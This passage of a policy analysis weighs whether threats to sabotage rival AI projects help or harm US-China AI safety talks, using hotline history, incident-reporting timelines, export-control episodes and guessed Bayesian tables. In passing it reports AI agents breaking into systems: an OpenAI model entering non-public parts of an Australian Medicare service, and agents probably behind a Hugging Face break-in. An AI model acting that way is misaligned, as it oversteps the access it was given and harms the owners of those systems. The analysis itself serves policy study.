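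Domestic politics made talks easier as well. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve them. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If that confidence made talks possible, a credible Chinese threat to American projects might make Trump less able to approve them.

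Suppose an observer starts with 60% on "no effect" and 20% each on "help" and "harm", and guesses that a thaw like this one had a 45% chance of happening under "no effect", 50% under "help" and 25% under "harm". After the thaw, the observer's probabilities would be 64%, 24% and 12%. The thaw is some evidence that the talk of sabotage has not done much damage, but almost no evidence that it has done any good.

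### How earlier lines behaved under strain

Washington and Beijing have had emergency lines for decades, and their record is poor.

| Date | Trigger | What failed or stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | Chinese officials did not take the ambassador's calls | A meeting after about 12 hours; China freed the crew after 11 days |
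| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | China cut off military talks | Agreement to resume after 15 months |
| February 2023 | An American jet shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused a call between defence chiefs | The defence chiefs next held talks after 14 months |
| July 2024 | The United States sold arms to Taiwan | China suspended arms control talks | The Lima statement, four months later |

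By 2001 the American and Chinese presidents had had a direct line for three years. Both governments urgently needed to talk, because the Chinese pilot had died and the American plane had landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The usual explanation for China's silence is that no official wanted to speak before the leadership had settled its position. If so, a better hotline would not have helped. An AI incident could lead to the same silence, because the officials on duty may not know for days what a model has done.

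The refusal in 2023 was more deliberate. The Pentagon asked for the call on the day of the shootdown, and China's defence ministry later said it had declined because the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. The United States had also withheld contact the day before the shootdown, when Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing. He did not go until June.

Countries that agree to reopen a hotline may not use it. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to unfreeze their military hotline.

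The last row of the table shows that governments can still reach an agreement after one of them suspends talks. China broke off its arms control talks in July 2024, but by November the leaders had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The statement was modest and needed no inspectors, which is probably why the suspension didn't prevent it.

Two of the four breakdowns concerned Taiwan, and none concerned a threat to a weapons programme or an AI project. An AI channel may therefore also close for reasons unrelated to sabotage threats.

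### From an agreement to an answered call

A hotline passes through four stages, and news reports often treat them as one.

| Stage | What outsiders could see | The AI channel by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Matching announcements | Done in September |
| Staffed | A named office at each end, with technical experts and interpreters | Nothing announced |
| Tested | Routine test messages or a joint exercise | Nothing announced |
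| Answered | A reply to a real warning | No known use |

The first hotline between Washington and Moscow went through these stages quickly. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the cables and teleprinters, and the line opened 71 days later. Operators then exchanged test messages every hour. The governments first made serious use of the line almost four years later, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

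On 17 November 2026, 53 days after the White House announced the AI channel, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not say who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The channel was not yet late by the standard of the 1963 hotline, since a line set up as quickly would have been in service by 5 December. But the 1963 memorandum already specified the equipment, while the September texts covered the AI channel in a single sentence.

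Defining an incident is harder than setting up a hotline. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

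Existing reporting rules set different deadlines. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report more serious incidents. The two sets of rules cover different events, but if the US government hears from a company only after two weeks, it can't warn China any sooner.

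In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, argues that the November round should settle a shared definition of major risk, which incidents must be reported, the deadline for reporting them, what information to share and the consequences for failing to report. An agreement on even the deadline would be far better evidence of progress than another joint announcement, because a government could visibly miss it.

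### What an incident notice would reveal

Once governments are using the channel to report incidents, observers could judge each notice by how soon it came, how detailed it was, whether it came before press reports and whether the other side replied. To assess timing, they would need to know when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, when the other government received notice and when the public learned of it.

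The Australian case shows why all four are necessary. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The press had reported the incident by 26 September. If the story broke that week, the intrusion had happened 82 to 117 days earlier, depending on its date in June.

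That interval is far too long for an emergency line, but we can't tell from it who was slow. OpenAI may have taken weeks to notice what its model had done, or known early and delayed telling the Australians, or told them promptly and left them to decide when to publish. Only the time between OpenAI discovering the incident and notifying the Australians measures its willingness to disclose, so the case can't fairly be used as a benchmark until public accounts include both dates.

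The Hugging Face attack, whose dates are better known, ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese and Washington had called Beijing within an hour of that finding, the notice would have been prompt relative to the discovery, but it would have come nine days after the attack began and four days after it became public. Until then, Beijing would have had to decide for itself whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

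The time taken to notify friendly countries of incidents provides a baseline for judging delays in notifying Beijing. Suppose, with invented figures, that allied governments are told of incidents at American companies an average of ten days after discovery, and Beijing is told after 40. Ordinary slowness would explain the first ten days, so politics could account for at most the other 30. If that gap widened after a sabotage threat, it would be a warning sign, even if the American and Chinese governments still praised the channel.

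The type of incident a state reports may be even more informative than how quickly it reports it. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the victim will probably find out anyway, so the sender gives up little by warning it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings includes unexpected behaviour during AI research among the incidents that the channel might cover. If such an accident happened inside a laboratory, a foreign government might never learn of it, and the details, like published fault records, could help a saboteur. A state that fears sabotage would therefore have reason to stop reporting laboratory accidents while still reporting intrusions abroad.

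Covert sabotage could also ruin the channel. A government whose training run fails for unknown reasons may use the channel to ask whether the other side was responsible. If it was, the other side has to confess, lie or say nothing. A lie that later comes out would discredit future assurances, including true ones about runaway agents. Supporters of MAIM want both deniable sabotage and steady communication, but these aims would conflict in an incident channel.

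Governments will keep most notices confidential, though outsiders would learn of some through leaks or when a company publishes its own account. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, but that protection would also leave observers with less evidence.

### How much each sign is worth

The table gives guessed probabilities for four events within a year of an explicit sabotage threat. The three hypotheses start equally likely.

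| Event | If threats harm | If they help | If they do nothing | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders praise AI cooperation again | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Harm 29%, help 36% |
| The threatened state gives early, detailed notice of an accident in its own AI project | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Harm 10%, help 65% |
| It reports intrusions abroad but stops reporting accidents at home | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Harm 66%, help 21% |
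| It stops answering an AI line that had worked, while other lines stay open | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Harm 68%, help 14% |

The second and third events can occur only if there are accidents to report, and the third also requires an established habit of reporting them, which neither government is known to have yet. For the first year or two, observers will mostly have to rely on leaders' statements and news about staffing and tests.

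| Sign | Lead time | Reliability of observation | Diagnosticity | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Long but erratic; nothing followed Lima for 18 months | Good for written texts, poor for one side's account | Close to none | Very low |
| Staffing and tests of the channel | Months | Fair, if governments announce them | Weak, since both sides want to avoid accidents in any case | Moderate, since experts and drills cost money |
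| Incident notices | Weeks, once notices are routine | Poor, because most will be confidential | About 7 for help over harm, on guessed figures | Moderate, since a false report risks exposure |
| An unanswered AI line | Days, and much of the harm may already have happened | Good if the caller complains publicly | About 5 for harm over help, if other lines stay open | Low, since refusing a call is free |

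The indicator in the last row depends heavily on its condition. In August 2022, China cut off military talks and also suspended cooperation on climate, drugs and illegal migration. Silence on an AI hotline then would have been evidence about the dispute over Taiwan rather than about deterrence against AI projects.

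## Retaliatory export measures

Retaliatory export measures are restrictions on exports that a government imposes in response to the other side's action. They are the signals whose timing is easiest to establish, because a government has to publish an export ban so that exporters know the rules, whereas it can ignore a hotline call without telling anyone.

The record of a retaliatory export measure can be exact, as it is for China's ban on selling certain minerals to the United States. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the second clause of Announcement No. 46 of 2024 in principle forbids sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers, and requires stricter checks on sales of graphite. China suspended the clause in November 2025 until 27 November 2026, and has now extended the suspension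 to 27 January 2027.

An observer can find the scope, start date and expiry date of such an order in minutes. Finding out why a government issued it is much harder, and none of the reasons on record so far is a threat to sabotage an AI project.

### Action and answer since 2024

| American action | Chinese answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: controls on chipmaking equipment and AI memory chips | 3 December: the minerals ban | 1 day |
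| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most of the world | 4 April: export licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: export restrictions extended to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | 9 October: much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| July 2026: restrictions on some foreign-made robots, among other measures | 5 August: tighter controls on drone exports, among other measures | 5 to 35 days |
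| 16 November 2026: rule on chips in overseas data centres | 17 November: a threat of countermeasures | 1 day for the threat; no announced countermeasure by 1 December |
| 25 November 2026: plan for a 20% tariff | 26 November: a protest | 1 day, in words only |

The American package of December 2024 also added 140 companies and other organisations to a trade blacklist, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). China responded by using its control over raw materials. In 2024 it refined 91% of the world's supply of the rare earth metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and machinery, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

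How long Beijing took to retaliate is weak evidence of how strongly it felt. It responded within a day in December 2024, but officials are unlikely to have drafted a ban on several minerals overnight, so the speed mostly suggests that they had one ready.

A short delay between an American measure and a Chinese one doesn't prove that the first caused the second. China's commerce ministry counts more than 20 measures against China by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) alone between the leaders' meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and 1 December 2026. That is about one every 20 days. If they came at random, a Chinese order would have a roughly 39% chance (1 − e^(−10/20)) of following one of them within ten days. Including other American agencies' measures would raise that chance.

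The events of 30 November 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a measure is retaliatory. China announced export controls on certain legged robots, and hours later three American departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. The advisory covered Chinese laws passed since the start of the year, so officials had probably been working on it for some time before the robot controls appeared.

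The motive for the robot controls is just as unclear. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as retaliation for the American robot restrictions of July, but also quotes Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who thinks China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. The second explanation fits the details better, because the controls apply to buyers everywhere and set technical thresholds, such as a speed of 20 kilometres an hour, that seem to have taken a long time to prepare.

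Official reasons are of limited help in identifying retaliation, because the orders use standard wording. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports the same reasons for the August drone controls, which were openly retaliatory. But according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called the August package a set of countermeasures and named the two American agencies that had provoked it. No such statement accompanied the robot controls.

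### From a threat to a fall in shipments

News reports often say a country is "cutting off" a mineral when it has only threatened to. A threat may be followed by a legal order, then enforcement of the order, then a fall in what buyers receive, but each step can happen without the next.

The December 2024 minerals ban hardly changed direct trade in gallium and germanium, two of its main targets. China had required export licences for both metals since August 2023, and Chinese customs data showed no direct shipments of either to the United States in the first ten months of 2024.

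Buyers got around the strict export order on antimony, which manufacturers use in flame retardants and ammunition, by getting it through other countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined.

The rare-earth licences of April 2025 had a far larger effect than the ban, even though they were legally the milder measure. China's total exports of rare-earth magnets fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier. American and Chinese negotiators agreed in London in June to get supplies moving, and exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes that month. Sales to the United States rose from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June.

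Suspending an order doesn't necessarily restore supply. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA (2026) that China's general licensing requirements for these minerals remain, as does a separate ban on exports to American military users. Officials can therefore slow deliveries without any public announcement by taking longer to process applications. In early November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, pressed China to keep its promises on rare earths and other minerals. A former senior official told The National that some in the American government believe China has "overpromised and underdelivered".

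Trade figures could reveal such a slowdown, but they arrive late. China usually publishes exports by product and destination around the 20th of the following month, but it releases the January and February figures together in March. If the minerals ban returned on 28 January 2027, outsiders would know about the order that day but would probably wait about seven weeks for the first figures on its effect. Companies often stock up before a deadline, so even a sharp fall in exports might partly reflect early buying.

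### The November 2026 episode

American law already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such rentals would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, with around three-quarters of the rented capacity in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. On those figures, data centres in South-East Asia would provide about 18% of China's total.

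The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, moved to restrict these rentals in November. Under the main provision, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which is less than 1% of the estimated compute at Huawei's Horinger campus.

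The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre already has, if the owner starts using them to provide restricted access. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting work between linked data centres, because BIS counts their combined capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

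BIS announced the rule on 15 November, filed it the next day and put it into force on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

Beijing may have extended the suspension because it wanted talks to continue. The export controls, an obvious means of retaliation, would have returned automatically on 28 November if the ministry had done nothing. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, calls the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. A lapse would also have soured Trump and Xi's planned meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

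The extension can also be read as China holding the ban in reserve to preserve its leverage until it sees how strictly BIS applies the new rule. The first suspension lasted a year and the second lasts two months, so Washington will soon have to worry about the ban again.

The length of the extension is weaker evidence for the second reading than it looks. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to extend their wider trade truce by two months, from 10 November to 10 January. That agreement came nearly two months before the chip rule, and officials may have copied its two-month interval for the minerals extension. China's decision to renew the suspension is more useful evidence than the length of the renewal.

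China also had reasons for restraint unrelated to AI talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing blames divisions inside the American administration for the latest controls and therefore wants to stay close to the president. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds a sign of those divisions in the BIS announcement, which unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Scott Bessent's Treasury is therefore both applying the pressure and conducting the AI talks.

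Suppose we apply the three hypotheses to chip controls instead of sabotage threats, and give each a starting probability of one third. We might guess that the chance of seeing a threat followed by a renewed suspension and two weeks without retaliation is 30% if chip controls harm talks, 55% if they help and 60% if they have no effect. The episode would then lower the probability of harm to about 21%, which is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.60), and raise the probability of help to 38% and of no effect to 41%. This suggests that the new rule did no immediate damage, but it doesn't show that the rule did any good.

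These figures are poor evidence of how sabotage threats affect talks. No government made such a threat that month, and the ministry was responding to a trade rule, so China would probably have acted much the same whether such threats help talks, harm them or have no effect. Chip controls, like sabotage, slow a rival's AI projects, but they are public and reversible, and American companies bear part of the cost in lost sales. A government that tolerates chip controls might react very differently to a damaged data centre.

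The ministry's complaints support this distinction. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports that on 1 December a spokesperson objected to the rule on overseas computing, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, investment restrictions and the FCC's measures. The spokesperson did not mention threats to disable AI projects, although Stokes's report and its alarming headlines had appeared in September. If Beijing regarded that talk as a serious official threat, this would have been a natural place to say so. The omission is a little more evidence for "no effect", though a commerce ministry might leave such a matter to the diplomats or the military.

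### Why the threat of countermeasures is still open

By 1 December the ministry had gone two weeks without announcing the countermeasures it threatened, longer than any of its three responses in 2024 and 2025 took. It would be premature to call the threat a bluff, because it depended on enforcement, much of which has yet to happen. BIS said on 1 December that some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission (Lin, 2026, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

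The effect on Chinese developers is also uncertain. Lin reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but already late, and that one source thought the new rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Either delay would give Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate than it had in November.

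On 25 November the Trump administration announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back* (2026). The tariff could double if the administration finds that China is not engaging adequately. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* says the plan stays within the truce's limits and that China's foreign ministry stopped short of threatening retaliation.

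As of early December, the Miami summit had not yet taken place. After it, the expiry dates could help show whether China is responding to tariffs or to the chip rule. The truce expires on 10 January and China's suspension of its minerals ban on 27 January. If the governments renew the truce but China lets the minerals ban return, the chip rule would explain the ban better than the tariff dispute. If both the truce and the suspension lapse, outsiders could not easily tell which dispute was responsible. If China extends the suspension again after BIS has started refusing permission to data centres, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the November extension.

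### Can retaliation bring the parties to the table?

Supporters of deterrence might point out that retaliation does not always harm negotiations, and the trade war of 2025 is their best example. By mid-April, American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods had risen above 100%. On 12 May, 38 days after China's first rare-earth controls that year, the two sides agreed in Geneva to cut them. When China widened its controls on 9 October, Trump threatened another 100% tariff the next day. But he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan 21 days after the wider controls were announced.

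The United States suspended its September rule on companies owned by blacklisted companies, and China suspended its October controls and later its minerals ban. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says China's export controls helped make Washington back down. This is plausible, given how quickly magnet shortages reached factories, though the tariffs were also hurting American importers and consumers.

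The resulting trade truce, however, did not settle the dispute over AI chips. China suspended the minerals ban it had imposed in response to the American chip rules of December 2024, but those rules stayed in place. Retaliation therefore helped end a tariff war that both governments wanted to end, but achieved much less against a policy that Washington regarded as a matter of national security. Limits on AI development would also fall under national security, so they would be harder to influence through retaliation.

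Other countries obtained talks without retaliating. According to The Standard, China was the only nation to retaliate with full force against the tariffs of April 2025, yet the United States has since made or pursued trade deals with the European Union, Japan and others. The comparison is imperfect because most of these countries are American allies and depend more than China does on American protection. But it suggests that China's retaliation may have improved its terms more than its chance of getting talks.

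Export controls also suit bargaining better than sabotage does. A government can suspend them for two months, see what the other side does, and suspend them again. The other side can check from its own imports whether supplies have returned. A state that promises to stop covert sabotage has no comparable way to prove it has stopped, since an absence of unexplained failures might only mean that it is waiting.

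In AI negotiations, a retaliatory measure may not mean that the talks have been harmed. Both agreements in 2025 came within six weeks of a new Chinese export control, one of them three weeks after the October order. Two cases are too few to establish a rule.

### A measure that would bear on deterrence

An export measure would be evidence about deterrence against AI projects if the government imposing it cited a sabotage threat as the reason or tied it to a suspension of AI talks. China has shown it will state its reasons when it wants to, as it did in August.

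Export controls that target AI inputs would suggest a response to sabotage threats only in combination with one of these. China's October 2025 controls already provided for case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses, and they were part of a dispute over trade restrictions. Gallium and germanium are also used in chips and fibre optics. An observer who treated every control on such materials as a response to sabotage threats would have counted several such responses since 2023, starting well before anyone had proposed MAIM.

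A link between the export order and AI talks would be more revealing. But because the officials who handle AI talks also handle trade, the link would be convincing only if trade talks continued, or if the order was written to end once the other side withdrew its threat.

The probabilities below are guesses for the year after an explicit sabotage threat, with the three hypotheses equally likely at the start.

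| Event | If threats harm | If they help | If they do nothing | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threatened state restricts an AI input and gives only "national security" as its reason | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Harm 38%, help 31% |
| It names the sabotage threat as its reason | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Harm 71%, help 24% |
| It names the threat and suspends AI talks while trade talks continue | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Harm 84%, help 11% |
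| It lifts such a restriction in return for a promise not to attack declared AI sites | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.005 | Harm 11%, help 84% |

If the second event happens, there is still a fair chance that the threat is helping, because a government may retaliate to gain something it can trade away, as China did in 2025. The fourth event would be among the best signs because the two sides would have agreed on a first rule about attacks on AI projects, although they would not yet have agreed on a verifiable limit on development.

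| Criterion | Ordinary export measure | Measure that names a sabotage threat and comes with a suspension of AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | About three to six weeks before the two agreements of 2025 | Probably short, since the talks have already stopped |
| Reliability of observation | Excellent for the order, poor for slow licensing, fair but late for shipments | Excellent for the order and its stated reason |
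| Diagnosticity | A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for harm over help, on guessed figures | About 8 for harm over help, on guessed figures |
| Resistance to manipulation | Moderate for a real ban, which costs exporters sales, and low for a threat | Moderate, because a government can name a false reason at no extra cost |

A government might cite a sabotage threat to justify an export control that it wanted for industrial reasons. If the other side publicly withdrew the threat and the control stayed in place, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that justification.
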